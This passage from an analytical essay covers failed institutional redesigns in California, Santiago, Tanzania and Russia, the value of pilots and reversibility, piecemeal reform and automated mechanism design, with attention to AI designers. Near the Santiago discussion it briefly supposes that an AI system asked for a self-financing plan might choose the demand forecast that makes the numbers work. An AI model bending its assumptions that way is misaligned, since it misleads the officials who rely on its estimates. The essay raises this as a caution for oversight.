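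Rilinger traces the mistake to the way the work was divided among separate teams, which were under a political deadline. The designers fell into three groups. Auction specialists thought that well-written rules would prevent gaming. Engineers assumed that sellers would go on bidding their costs, as they had under regulation, and that a phone call would fix any problem. Economists who studied industries expected sellers to exploit their position, but thought market power changed slowly, as companies bought and sold power stations. All three groups concluded that light oversight would be enough. Their managers discussed oversight in such general terms that nobody noticed the groups had incompatible reasons for that conclusion.

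Part of the evidence for this explanation comes from a smaller crisis in 1998, when prices in a market for reserve power reached levels such as $9,999 a megawatt-hour. Neither the engineers nor the economists could explain the data, so the operator's board put them in one team. They taught each other with small examples on paper, closed several loopholes and devised a test, much like the calculation above, for whether demand could be met without a given seller. Their success suggests that a concrete problem could have exposed the disagreement earlier, although Rilinger grants that no historian can prove it. The monitors also warned the federal regulator, which largely ignored them. For almost a year after the larger crisis began, the regulator treated the high prices as a sign of shortage.

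Other accounts blame other causes. According to the Cato Institute's review of Rilinger's later book, generators and traders blamed scarce power and capped retail prices that kept people from using less, while the utilities and the state government blamed the traders. Harvard Magazine's *The California Meltdown* (2001) blames the combination of free wholesale prices and fixed retail prices, along with a ban on long-term contracts that would have protected the utilities. Hogan's *Electricity Market Design* (2019) blames the separation of the exchange from the grid operator, a political compromise he had criticised in 1995. In January 2000, months before prices rose, the federal regulator called the resulting method of managing congested lines "fundamentally flawed".

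Wholesale electricity spending rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 21 per cent of the increase to higher production costs and 20 per cent to the extra profit that efficient plants earn in any competitive market when costs rise. They attributed the remaining 59 per cent to market power, so scarcity explains less than half of the increase.

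Scholars still disagree about whether generators deliberately held back supply. Rilinger writes that twenty years of litigation established that they did. Hogan says nobody has confirmed a single case, and cites a review by the federal regulator's staff. But that review covered only the days of the worst blackouts, and the staff called their conclusion very narrow. *Failure by Design* (Rilinger 2024) treats the crisis as an example of the practical limits of market design. The explanations for the crisis are compatible. Scarcity gave sellers their power, the retail freeze and the contract ban left buyers unable to protect themselves, and weak oversight let the overcharging continue.

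### Santiago's buses

Bus drivers in Santiago, Chile, used to be paid per passenger, so they raced each other to the stops. *Transantiago* (Gómez-Lobo, 2007) reports that someone died in an accident involving a bus every three days on average. But the same incentive kept the average wait below four minutes. Bus routes reached new housing estates within a week of their opening, according to *Propuesta conclusiones* (Allende, Burgos and colleagues, 2018), the findings that seven members of Chile's Congress proposed for an inquiry in late 2007.

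The replacement, Transantiago, was meant to end the racing. Short feeder routes would take people to main bus lines and the Metro, and a smart card would cover the whole trip. A few large companies would run the buses, and their income would hardly depend on how many passengers they carried. The government also required fares to cover all costs, including the card system and some of the infrastructure, without rising above their old level.

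Planning software calculated how many buses this would take. *The Experience of Reforming Bus Concessions in Santiago de Chile* (Hurtubia and Leonhardt, 2021) reports that the estimate rose from 5,162 to 6,697 after planners assumed that the promised bus corridors would not be available. A later scenario gave 4,704, and the government invited bids for 4,532. The planners had been right to doubt the corridors. *Transantiago, five years after its launch* (Muñoz, Batarce and Hidalgo, 2013) reports that the city had 13 kilometres of them in 2007, on a main network of more than 1,500. By 2009 the city was running 6,572 buses, within 2 per cent of the discarded estimate of 6,697. The match was partly luck, since the routes and the mix of bus sizes had also changed.

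Allende and colleagues say that planners cut the fleet because 6,500 buses would have raised the fare. When the government first asked for bids, with 5,200 buses, no bidder would accept the fare it wanted. It kept the fare and reduced the fleet. The official whose unit had worked on the larger plans told the inquiry that she had warned nobody about the cut. She said everyone had relied on nobody else objecting.

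The consultants who ran the scenarios deny any manipulation. In Fernández y De Cea Ingenieros' *Comentario a documento de Quijada, Tirachini, Henríquez y Hurtubia sobre Transantiago*, they point out that later plans used bigger buses, so that counting vehicles exaggerates the cut. Their own figures, in units of one 80-passenger bus, are these:

| Stage | What changed | Buses needed on the road |
|---|---|---|
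| Scenario 8 | Starting point, with 587,000 trips in the morning peak hour | 6,738 |
| Scenario 9 | Forecast lowered to 559,000 trips; a new bus size allowed a tighter fit | 6,031 |
| Scenario 11 | Minimum service cut from six buses an hour to five, or four on the outskirts | 5,799 |
| Winning bids | Companies' offers, less spare buses | About 5,000 |

Officials lowered the trip forecast on their own authority, although experts had disagreed about it from the start. The consultants say they had no part in the last step and warned of a shortfall in 2004 and again in 2006. Both sides have an interest here, since the consultants were defending their reputation and Hurtubia had co-written the report that accused them. But even the consultants' figures show a cut of about a quarter. Every change had a respectable reason, so nobody had to falsify a number, and every change brought the plan closer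 to covering its costs. Together with the failed first tender, this pattern is good evidence that the financial target determined the assumptions.

The new system replaced the old one across the whole city on 10 February 2007. Neither the satellite tracking of buses nor the payment system worked. The day before the launch, officials had agreed to pay the companies fixed sums until May, however many buses they ran, so a company saved money each time it left a bus in the depot. The permanent contracts were hardly better, because they made up 90 per cent of any revenue lost through low ridership. A company that drove away a fifth of its passengers would lose only 2 per cent of its income.

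The last scenario had forecast an average wait of 4.99 minutes. *Transantiago* (Muñoz and de Grange, 2009) reports an actual wait that month of 11.9 minutes per trip, although the two figures may not count changes of bus in the same way. Passengers crowded into the Metro, where annual ridership rose from 331 million in 2006 to 601 million in 2007. Transantiago was supposed to pay for itself but soon lost tens of millions of dollars a month.

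Officials then added buses and corridors and tied the companies' pay to the number of passenger places they offered. Companies responded by concentrating buses on busy routes, so officials added measures of distance, frequency and regularity. By 2011 some drivers were skipping stops to meet the targets, as Goodhart's law would suggest. Service still improved. The average wait fell to 5.6 minutes by February 2009, and Gómez-Lobo (2012), in *The ups and downs of a public transport reform*, judges the system reasonably satisfactory by the end of 2009.

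The recovery helps to settle a dispute about why the system failed. Allende and colleagues reject some officials' claim that the design was sound and only its execution failed. Hurtubia and Leonhardt cite research that blames the contracts more than the routes. The system kept most of its feeder-and-main-line structure while it recovered, so the basic route layout was probably not the main fault. But the fleet and the contracts were also part of the design, and better execution on launch day could not have put 6,500 buses on the road.

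### Tanzania's planned villages

In the 1960s most Tanzanian farmers lived in scattered homesteads. President Julius Nyerere wanted them to move to villages, where the state could give them schools, clinics and clean water. They would farm partly in common, using modern methods, and Nyerere expected harvests to grow. Moving was voluntary at first, and some farmers in the Ruvuma region set up successful communal villages on their own initiative, but the ruling party disbanded their association in 1969. Few people moved elsewhere in the country, and in 1973 Nyerere made living in villages compulsory.

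In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), James Scott describes what followed. Within about three years officials moved at least five million people, some in army lorries, and in places burned houses so that the owners could not return. They often put the new villages along roads, where they could easily reach and count the residents, even if the soil was poor or the fields were a long walk away. Farmers had known which corner of their land stayed wet in a dry year and which crops to mix there, but most of that knowledge was useless in a new place. Food production fell, and the country had to import grain.

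Scott thinks the worst planning disasters happen when a state simplifies a society in order to administer it, its leaders have great faith in scientific planning and are willing to use force, and the public is too weak to resist. Officials in Tanzania took the orderly look of villages as a sign that their farms worked well.

Critics object that the villages cannot explain the whole food shortage, because drought struck in 1973 and 1974, oil prices jumped and the government paid farmers little for their crops. Schooling and water supplies, which the plan was also meant to improve, did improve in the 1970s. The political scientist Leander Schneider argues in *High on Modernity?* (2007) that officials hurried people into villages with very little planning or expert advice, so an excess of scientific planning cannot be what went wrong. Scott also chose to study failures. Vaccination campaigns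 and city sewers overrode local custom too, and they saved many lives.

Schneider's objection matters most for judging an AI system's plans. On Scott's account, a planner with better knowledge of soils and rainfall would still tend to overlook whatever the maps left out. Schneider's objection suggests that better plans might have helped, but that officials competing to move people quickly would have ignored them. On either account, the farmers could no longer refuse to move, and their earlier refusal had been the clearest sign that the villages would leave them worse off.

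### Russia's mass privatisation

In October 1992 the Russian government began giving every citizen a voucher to buy shares in state firms. By mid-1994 it had privatised about 15,000 medium-sized and large firms. Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, economists who worked on the programme, argued for speed in *Privatizing Russia* (1995) because politicians were using state firms for their own purposes, managers were already taking assets for themselves, and the reformers might soon lose office. To win over the people who could block the plan, the government let workers and managers buy 51 per cent of their own firm cheaply, and most firms chose that option. The reformers expected these first owners to sell to better ones, and all owners to demand honest courts.

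Many owners looted their firms instead. Bernard Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova argued in 2000 that the looting was predictable, because stealing from a firm paid better than improving it and hardly anyone went to prison for it. Black and Kraakman had helped draft Russia's company law, so they were partly criticising their own work. Over the 1990s Russia's measured output fell by about 40 per cent. Men's life expectancy dropped from about 64 years in 1990 to below 58 in 1994.

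Privatisation cannot explain the whole collapse. Output was already falling in 1991, before the first voucher auction, and it fell further in Ukraine, which privatised more slowly. Shleifer and the political scientist Daniel Treisman add that the official figures exaggerate the fall, because Soviet statistics counted goods that nobody wanted. The best evidence compares individual firms over time. David Brown, John Earle and Álmos Telegdy (2006) found that privatisation to domestic owners raised productivity by about 15 per cent in Romania and 8 per cent in Hungary, but lowered it by about 3 per cent in Russia. The programme therefore did not bring the improvement its designers had forecast, but a productivity loss of about 3 per cent could not by itself have caused the collapse.

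The evidence on deaths is harder to interpret. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) compared post-communist countries and linked mass privatisation to a 12.8 per cent rise in the death rate of working-age men. Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied that the link disappeared once the analysis allowed for even a short delay before privatisation affected health, or for a separate underlying trend in each country. They found no link across Russia's regions either. Other economists attribute many of the deaths to the end of Mikhail Gorbachev's campaign against alcohol, which had kept heavy drinkers alive for a few more years. A later study of Russian towns that depended on one industry found that mortality among working-age men was about 13 per cent higher where privatisation was fast, which supports Stuckler, King and McKee.

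Researchers agree that the deaths happened but still dispute their cause. The government had freed most prices in January 1992, Soviet trade had broken down, and the whole country received vouchers at once. No part of Russia kept the old rules under otherwise identical conditions, so researchers have had to argue over statistical adjustments ever since.

### What a more capable designer would change

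| Cause | California | Santiago | Tanzania | Russia | Would a more capable AI designer remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model | Engineers expected sellers to bid their costs | Contracts assumed companies would run buses with little reason to | Officials overlooked soil, water and walking distance | Reformers expected owners to improve firms | Often, if the facts are on record |
| Altered assumptions | Not a main cause | Officials lowered demand and service until fares covered costs | Not a main cause | Not a main cause | No |
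| Missing oversight | Monitors had no power to punish | Officials could not track buses or credibly cancel contracts | Farmers had no way to refuse | Courts did not stop looting | It could point out the gap but not fill it |
| Everything changed at once | A dozen linked markets | Routes, payment and contracts | Homes, fields and farming methods | Ownership across the economy, soon after prices | Only if the government accepted a slower plan |
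| No way back | Utilities had sold their power stations | The old network was gone and the contracts ran for years | Officials had destroyed houses | Reformers wanted the change to be permanent | Only if the government wanted one |

AI would help most with redesigns that failed because their models were wrong. An engineer who worked on California's market software told a congressional hearing that one of the games sellers could play dated to the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Cournot and was taught in every American university. An AI system playing a greedy seller could probably have found that game, and the Death Star scheme as well, before the markets opened. It could also have calculated what a Santiago bus company would earn by leaving its buses in the depot. It would have had much more trouble in Tanzania, where farmers had not written down what they knew about their land.

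A more capable system would not have solved the problem of altered assumptions in Santiago, where the software had already produced roughly the right fleet size. Told to find a plan that pays for itself at the old fare, such a system would find one faster, and might itself choose the demand forecast that makes revenue cover costs. An official can guard against this by asking for every earlier estimate, with a list of what changed between them and who asked for each change. In Santiago, anyone who saw the estimates of 6,697 and 4,532 buses together would have known to ask why they differed.

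Better warnings do little if nobody has the power to act on them. California's monitors found signs of market power in 1998, two years before the crisis, and Santiago's consultants gave their last warning five months before the launch. Governments also chose the scale and speed of all four changes, and Russia's deliberately left no way back. A designer with a strong record may even tempt a government to go faster. Germán Correa, who had led the early planning of Transantiago, told the inquiry that the World Bank, at a meeting there in 2003, said it would have doubted any other Latin American country's ability to carry out such a plan but had no doubts about Chile.

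## Deciding how much testing a proposal needs

Testing a redesign costs money and delays any benefits. Some proposals need years of testing and others need hardly any, and an official can often tell which before testing begins.

### What a test is worth

Suppose an AI system proposes a reform that would run for ten years. With probability 0.6 it does good worth 100 a year, and with probability 0.4 it does harm worth 120 a year, in millions of pounds, say. The government can adopt it for good, or it can first spend a year and 10 million on a pilot, which is too small to do noticeable good or harm itself. These are the ten-year totals:

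| What the government does | If the reform is good | If it is harmful | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts it irreversibly | 1,000 | −1,200 | 120 |
| Waits a year, learns nothing, then adopts it | 900 | −1,080 | 108 |
| Runs a pilot that reveals the truth | 890 | −10 | 530 |
| Runs a pilot that misleads a fifth of the time | 710 | −226 | 336 |
| Adopts it at once, and can undo it after a year for 50 | 1,000 | −170 | 532 |
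| The same, but harm takes five years to show | 1,000 | −650 | 340 |

Irreversible adoption is worth 0.6 × 1,000 − 0.4 × 1,200 = 120, so a government that can only adopt or reject the reform should adopt it. An accurate pilot gives up a year of benefits but lets the government drop a harmful reform, which raises the value to 0.6 × 900 − 10 = 530. A pilot that misleads a fifth of the time will sometimes cause the government to reject a good reform or adopt a harmful one, but it is still worth far more than no pilot. The government would do equally well without a pilot only if the pilot misled about 42 per cent of the time.

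If the government can undo full adoption after a year for 50, adopting at once is worth 532, slightly more than the accurate pilot. The option to reverse a reform can therefore replace a pilot, but in this example only if reversal costs less than 55 and a year of full use shows whether the reform works. If full use misled officials as often as the poor pilot does, adopting at once would also be worth about 336.

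Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, worked out the principle for decisions about land. A government can build on a valley now or later, but once it has built, it cannot get the valley back. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the model and gives the value of keeping the choice open. In slightly simplified notation it is

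$$E\big[\max\{B_0(\theta), B_1(\theta)\}\big] - \max\big\{E[B_0(\theta)],\, E[B_1(\theta)]\big\}$$

where *B*₁ is the later benefit with the building, *B*₀ is the later benefit without it, θ is whatever nobody knows yet, and *E* is the average over the possibilities. The left-hand term is the result for someone who learns θ and then chooses. The right-hand term is for someone who has to choose on averages. The difference is never negative. For the reform, the two terms are 540 and 108, so keeping the choice open is worth 432. Take away the 12 that the government could expect to gain in the first year and the 10 that the pilot costs, and 410 remains, which is the gap between 530 and 120.

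Even a government that cares only about average outcomes, with no dislike of risk, should run the pilot. But as Fisher stresses, postponing a decision is valuable only because the decision maker learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. A government that waits a year and learns nothing loses 12.

The calculation also depends on the probability of 0.6, which may come from the same AI system that made the proposal. If the probability is above about 92 per cent, the government should skip the pilot, because a year's delay would do more harm than the pilot would be expected to prevent. Suppose the system's estimate is 95 per cent and the government relies on it. Skipping the pilot gains 45 if the estimate is right, but loses 410 if the true probability is 60 per cent. Before cancelling a test because of a confident forecast, an official should therefore want evidence that the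 system's confident forecasts usually come true.

### Six questions to ask first

Officials seldom have such exact numbers for a real proposal, but they can usually find out what the numbers would depend on. Three proposals can serve as examples. A city wants to break ties in its school lottery by giving each child one random number for all schools instead of a separate number at each. A finance ministry wants a carbon tax, with rates per tonne set out for the next twenty years. A parliament is considering proportional representation in place of constituencies that elect one member each.

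| Question | Lottery tie-break | Carbon tax schedule | Electoral system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can anyone list the possible actions and outcomes? | Yes. Parents rank schools, and each child gets a place or does not | Partly. Firms may burn less, move abroad or lobby for exemptions | No. Parties may split, merge, make pacts or change their policies |
| Does any guarantee hold whatever people believe? | Yes. Under deferred acceptance, honest ranking stays safe | The rate is certain for now, but emissions are not | Only the arithmetic that turns votes into seats |
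| How soon would harm show? | On the day of the offers, if somebody looks | In months for fuel bills, in years for closed factories | After several elections |
| Can the government undo it? | Yes, for next year's children | It can cut the rate but not reopen the factories | Only with the votes of members who won seats under it |
| Can people opt out? | Some can move or pay for a private school | No, but they can use less fuel | No |
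| How much must change at once? | One step in a computer program | One tax, which can start low | Every constituency, on the same day |

When the possible actions are few enough to list, analysts can check them without a trial, and a guarantee such as strategy-proofness reduces how much they have to check. Whether a proposal can be tested by adopting it in full depends on how quickly it could do harm and how hard it would be to reverse. People who can opt out limit their own losses, and their leaving is a warning to officials. Tanzania's farmers could no longer give that warning after 1973. If many rules change on the same day, officials may see that something went wrong but not know which change caused it.

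The tie-break rule needs little testing. Analysts can confirm that honest ranking stays safe, rerun last year's lists under the new rule and then use it for a year. But they have to check the right number. Boston's mistake about the order of filling seats was visible in the results every year, yet the accidental loss of neighbourhood priority lasted from 2005 to 2013, according to *Minimalist Market Design* (Sönmez, 2023). The error is easy to miss. In an online experiment that Sönmez cites, about 40 per cent of participants believed that the order made no difference.

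The calculation left out that a carbon tax may do less good the easier it is to undo. A steelmaker choosing a furnace that will last thirty years may ignore a tax that it expects the next government to abolish. That expectation is reasonable, since Australia introduced a carbon price in 2012 and repealed it in 2014. A pilot in one region would probably give misleading results, because firms could shift production across the regional border and would know that the pilot would end. Officials would learn more from a low national rate that rises on a published schedule, although responses to a low rate may be a poor guide to responses to a high one.

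Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that irreversibility is poorly defined, because time runs in one direction and any loss is in a sense irreversible. Even with the school lottery, the city can restore the old rule next year, but a child who spent this year at the wrong school does not get the year back. An official should therefore ask for a list of what reversing a change would restore, what it would cost and who would still be worse off.

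The electoral system gets the worst answer to nearly every question. Voters and parties will adapt to it in ways nobody can list, and no clever rule removes the problem. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if at least three candidates could win, any voting rule without an element of chance either lets one voter dictate the result or sometimes rewards voters for misreporting what they want. People also disagree about what would count as harm. The philosopher Karl Popper preferred two-party systems because voters can see which party to blame, whereas coalitions blur responsibility. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* objects that the American two-party system often divides power between the parties, which also blurs responsibility.

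A bad electoral system would also make other mistakes harder to correct, since voters use elections to remove a government whose reforms have failed. An AI system may reasonably suggest electoral rules, and researchers may test them on volunteers. But no experiment reproduces what parties will do when control of a country is at stake, and local elections provide only partial evidence.

### Changing one thing at a time

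Testing is hardest when much changes at once, so a natural response is to propose smaller changes. Popper argued for this in a 1940 lecture, which leontrolski (2022) reprints in *Karl Popper on rewrites*. He preferred the piecemeal engineer, who looks for the worst existing evils and alters one institution at a time, such as health insurance or the courts. A "Utopian" engineer instead draws up a blueprint for a whole society and rebuilds towards it. If a piecemeal change goes wrong, the damage is limited and the engineer can adjust the change. People also find it easier to agree that something is causing suffering than to agree on an ideal.

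Popper also argued that a government that is rebuilding everything will face complaints from all sides and must ignore most of them to finish the job, so it has no way to notice the justified ones. Popper rejected the objection that small experiments reveal nothing about a large society, because a new tax or a new kind of insurance is already an experiment under realistic conditions. Engineers can plan a whole factory in advance only because they have already made their mistakes on earlier machines. Popper added that no manufacturer would put a new engine into production from a blueprint alone, even one by the greatest expert. A blueprint by a very capable AI system would also need testing first.

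Popper used "small" to mean that a reform changes few institutions, not that it affects few people. A new tax is a piecemeal reform, yet everybody pays it, and the single new road in Braess's example made every driver's trip longer. So changing one thing makes a failure easier to understand but does not guarantee that the failure will be small. It is also hard to tell whether a reform is piecemeal while it is under way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal when he wrote his main political works.

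Sönmez, who worked on kidney exchange and on Boston's schools, turned a similar idea into a working method called minimalist market design. The designer first finds out what the people who run and use an institution want it to achieve. If the institution falls short, the designer traces the failure to its cause and changes only that, because an outsider rarely knows what every part is for. Sönmez borrows an example from the writer G. K. Chesterton, in which a reformer wants to clear away a fence across a road because he sees no use for it. Chesterton's advice was not to let the reformer remove the fence until he can explain why it is there.

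An AI system is usually an outsider of this kind, and an institution's data may not show its purposes. In 2005 Boston could choose between two strategy-proof replacements for its old school assignment procedure. A task force recommended one that in effect let children trade their priorities at different schools. The school department's leaders rejected it, partly because trading would draw attention away from the reasons for granting those priorities. A designer who looked only at the assignments would not have known about this concern.

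The American spectrum auctions show what a minimal repair looks like. At first, bidders could enter any amount above the minimum, and some companies used the last few digits to send each other messages, such as the number of a licence they wanted. In 1998 the Justice Department sued three companies over coded bids. The FCC kept the auction but made bidders choose from a menu of set increases, so they could no longer put messages in the digits. It also let each bidder withdraw bids in only two rounds, because companies had been using withdrawals to punish rivals. Because the FCC repaired one fault at a time, bidders could still see who had made which bid, and so whom to punish, for about a decade, until it began hiding their identities in 2008.

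Sönmez chose the examples in the book, and the FCC's officials were not following the method, so the cases illustrate it but don't show how often it works. Sönmez also accepts that the method may be wrong for an institution whose purpose is seriously flawed or many of whose parts are doubtful. A minimalist could have improved how Santiago's old bus companies scheduled their drivers, but the drivers would have kept racing as long as their pay depended on how many passengers they carried.

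### The case against caution

While officials test a good reform, people go on living under the bad rule it would replace. An extra year of trials for New York's new school procedure would have left roughly 27,000 more children at schools they had not listed. People harmed by delay are easy to overlook because nobody made a decision that harmed them. Delay can also prevent a reform altogether. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* points out that waiting sometimes means missing a key opportunity. But Russia's reformers said the same about privatisation, so officials should ask why the opportunity will close and who says so.

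Another objection is that small reforms can stop short of the best policies. Alexander (2024), in *We can work it out*, accuses Popper of offering a false choice between single reforms and rebuilding everything. Many problems are linked, so solving one alone makes another worse. Alexander compares a society's possible policies to a landscape in which height stands for how well things go. A reformer who only steps uphill will stop on the nearest hilltop, which may be far below the highest. Alexander would tackle linked problems together and accept that things may get worse for a while. His examples are Roosevelt's New Deal and the reforms of Clement Attlee's post-war British government.

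The cement town from earlier has this structure. Competition alone reduces cement's net benefit from £800 to zero. A tax of £40 a tonne on dust, with the monopoly still in place, reduces it to £600, because the monopolist cuts sales to 20 tonnes. A town that tried the reforms separately would therefore abandon each of them. If it introduced both together, the benefit would stay at £800, and £1,600 that used to be the monopolist's profit would go to the public as tax.

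This example works because the arithmetic is known. A reformer who makes people worse off at first needs a good reason to believe that they will end up better off than they started, and Alexander agrees with Popper that nobody knows enough to plan a whole society, citing the Soviet attempt. The New Deal and Attlee's reforms succeeded with enthusiastic public support, but they are also hand-picked examples. Santiago's planners changed routes, fares and contracts together because these were linked, and passengers suffered from the errors. Linked problems justify a package of reforms when somebody can explain how the links work, but they also make the package harder to test, and the order of the reforms may matter.

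People may also favour existing rules merely because they exist. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Researchers offered both groups the same six combinations of reliability and price. About 60 per cent of customers with reliable service and 58 per cent of those with the cheaper, less reliable service chose to keep what they had. Under 6 per cent of each group chose the other group's service. Some customers may have had reason to keep their service because they had chosen their home or equipment to suit it, but the paper also cites experiments in which people prefer whichever option the researchers label as the current one.

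Their remedy, which they devised for debates about enhancing human intelligence, is the reversal test. They ask anyone who thinks that raising a quantity would do harm whether lowering it would do harm too. Suppose an official opposes raising a carbon tax from £50 to £60 and also opposes cutting it to £40. Most possible rates are not the best one, so it would be a coincidence if the present rate were. The official therefore has to explain why £50 is better than the rates on either side.

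There may be a good reason to keep the current arrangement. The burden of switching can exceed the benefit, which is why Bostrom and Ord doubt whether the United States should adopt the metric system. The possible losses may also be much larger than the possible gains. But uncertainty alone is not a reason to keep it, since the results of a change could be better than expected as well as worse.

Such explanations can conceal bias, so Bostrom and Ord add a double reversal test. Suppose the world oil price falls and the official agrees to raise the carbon tax from £50 to £60 to keep the price of petrol the same for drivers. If he would not cut the tax back to £50 once the oil price recovers, he accepts a £60 tax at normal oil prices, and it is hard to see why he opposed it before.

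The test works for quantities that can go up or down, such as a tax rate or the share of school places that a city reserves for neighbours. It is harder to apply to proportional representation, which has no obvious opposite. Bostrom and Ord concede that the test is less decisive for large changes, and that it may change fewer minds about economic policy, where people have more experience of change. An AI system could use the test to challenge a refusal to adjust a tax, but not to argue for replacing a constitution.

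Chesterton's fence and the reversal test seem to place the burden of proof on opposite sides, but Bostrom and Ord suggest how to reconcile them. They allow that evolution may have brought a feature of the human body close to its best value, provided that the environment has not changed and that evolution favoured what is good for people. Old institutions deserve deference on similar conditions. The rules of the residency match had survived for decades, but they dated from a time when few doctors were married to each other, so their age was no evidence that they suited couples. Santiago's bus races had survived too, because they suited the drivers. By contrast, Tanzanian farmers chose their own scattered plots, lived on what they grew there and still farmed under the same rains.

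The case for caution is strong where mistakes are hard to undo and a test can catch them, and weak where the old rule is doing measurable harm and the new one is easy to reverse. Anyone who defends an old rule should be able to name what it protects or what harm changing it would do, and anyone who asks for another test should say which result would change the decision and when it will arrive. The city can rerun last year's school lists, which might take a week. The finance ministry can try a low tax rate for a few years. Parliament can't test a new electoral system beforehand, so the faults of the old one would have to be serious enough to justify changing it without a trial.

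## Checking what has been proved about an AI-designed mechanism

The city could change its school lottery with little testing partly because economists had already proved that, under deferred acceptance, families can't get a better school by misreporting their preferences. A proof costs far less than a pilot and doesn't require anyone to live under a rule that may turn out to be bad. Computers now design mechanisms that also come with guarantees, but some of these are only measurements on simulated bidders, not theorems. Even a theorem applies only to people who behave as its assumptions describe.

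### Algorithms for self-interested participants

Algorithm designers usually assume that computers will follow instructions. In *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*, Nisan and Ronen (2001) pointed out that computers on the internet belong to different owners, who will program them to serve their own interests. They proposed adding payments to algorithms so that owners would report their costs honestly.

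Suppose a message can travel over two links in a row, which cost their owners £3 and £2, or over a single link that costs its owner £9. The algorithm picks the cheaper route. It pays each owner on that route the cost of the best route without their link, minus the cost of the rest of the chosen route. The first owner gets £9 − £2 = £7 and the second gets £9 − £3 = £6. Neither can raise their payment by exaggerating, because it depends only on other people's reports. This is the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which generalises the second-price piano sale. Honest reports do not guarantee a low bill, however. The sender pays £13 in total, although the owner of the single link would have carried the message for £9.

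Nisan and Ronen's main problem was harder. Several machines must finish a batch of jobs as early as possible, and only each machine's owner knows how long it takes to do each job. A simple strategy-proof mechanism gives each job to the machine that is fastest at it and pays that machine's owner according to the second-fastest time. Suppose there are ten jobs and ten machines, one of which needs 60 minutes for any job while the others need 61. The mechanism gives all ten jobs to the first machine, which takes 600 minutes, whereas giving each machine one job would take 61.

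With *n* machines, this mechanism can take up to *n* times as long as the best schedule. Nisan and Ronen conjectured that no strategy-proof mechanism can guarantee anything better without making random choices, and Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács confirmed this in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture* (2023). Random choices can improve the guarantee by a factor of two at most, because Wang, Xu and Zhang proved in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling* (2026) that no mechanism that makes honesty best on average can guarantee a ratio below (*n* + 1)/2, which is 5.5 for ten machines. This loss comes from the requirement of honesty alone, so a faster computer cannot reduce it, but more information can. Nisan and Ronen showed that an optimal mechanism exists if the designer can observe how long each job took before paying for it.

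### Design as a search

People designed those mechanisms by hand. Conitzer and Sandholm, in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, proposed in 2002 that a computer should find the mechanism instead, an approach called automated mechanism design. The designer lists the possible outcomes, the preferences that each person might have and how likely those preferences are. Let *q*(*o* | *t*) be the probability that the mechanism picks outcome *o* when people report preferences *t*, and let *V*ᵢ(*o*, *t*ᵢ) be what that outcome is worth to person *i*. Without payments, the computer's task is to

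$$\text{maximise } E\Big[\sum_o q(o \mid t)\,\big(V_1(o,t_1) + \dots + V_n(o,t_n)\big)\Big]$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_o q(o \mid t)\,V_i(o,t_i) \ \ge\ \sum_o q(o \mid r_i, t_{-i})\,V_i(o,t_i)$$

for each of the *n* people, every *t* and every false report *r*ᵢ. Here *E* is the average over the preferences that people might have, and *t*₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's reports. The first line is the expected total value to everybody, and the second is strategy-proofness. A version in Conitzer (2026), in *Open problem*, adds payments that must sum to zero and a condition that nobody loses by taking part.

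*Automated Mechanism Design*, a chapter of Conitzer's doctoral thesis, applies the method to a divorce. An arbitrator must decide what happens to a couple's painting. Each spouse has an 80 per cent chance of being lukewarm about it and a 20 per cent chance of being strongly attached. Owning the painting is worth 2 to a lukewarm spouse and 100 to an attached one. Keeping joint ownership and hanging it in a museum is worth half as much to each. Seeing the other spouse get it is worth 0, and seeing it burned is worth −10. The computer found these rules, and the totals follow from the figures above:

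| What the arbitrator requires | Best rule found | Expected total value |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty is best whatever the other spouse reports | The husband always gets the painting | 21.6 |
| Honesty is best if the other spouse is honest | Museum if both report being lukewarm; if only one reports attachment, that spouse gets it; burn it if both do | 32.5 |
| The same, with chance allowed | As above, but roughly a coin toss if both are lukewarm, and only a 45 per cent chance of burning if both are attached | 35.1 |
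| Honesty is best whatever the other reports, with payments allowed | The wife gets it if she reports attachment, and pays 2; otherwise the husband gets it | 36.9 |

The first rule ignores the reports. It could just as well have favoured the wife. Fairness was not part of the objective, so it did not affect which rule the computer chose.

The second rule is worth 50 per cent more than the first, but the threat of burning works only if each spouse believes the other may well be attached to the painting. Suppose a lukewarm wife exaggerates. If her husband is lukewarm, she gets the painting, worth 2 to her, instead of a museum share worth 1. If he is attached, the painting is burned, which is worth −10 to her. With a 20 per cent chance that he is attached, honesty is worth 0.8 to her and exaggeration −0.4. If she thinks the chance is only 5 per cent, honesty is worth 0.95 and exaggeration 1.4.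 Exaggerating is better for her whenever she thinks the chance is below one in eleven. So although the computer's solution was correct for the probabilities the designer entered, two spouses who each think the other is almost certainly lukewarm may both exaggerate, and the arbitrator will then burn a painting that either would have been glad to keep.

If the mechanism may use chance, the task is a linear program, which computers solve quickly when there are few participants and few possible preferences. Conitzer and Sandholm proved that the version without chance is NP-complete, which means nobody knows a method that stays fast on all large cases. In practice, both versions become too large to solve. If two bidders compete for three items, each with five possible values, then each bidder has 125 possible lists of values, which makes 15,625 combinations. In each combination the computer has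 to rule out 125 reports by each bidder, which takes almost four million constraints in total.

*Optimal Auctions through Deep Learning* (Dütting, Feng and colleagues, 2017) reports that solving that case took 69 hours. The solution covers only five possible values, so bidders' real values were rounded to the nearest of the five before the auction was run. The auction sometimes charged bidders more than the items were worth to them. This overcharging also inflated its revenue, which was 1.53, compared with 1.29 for a rival method that overcharged nobody.

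### Neural auctions and regret

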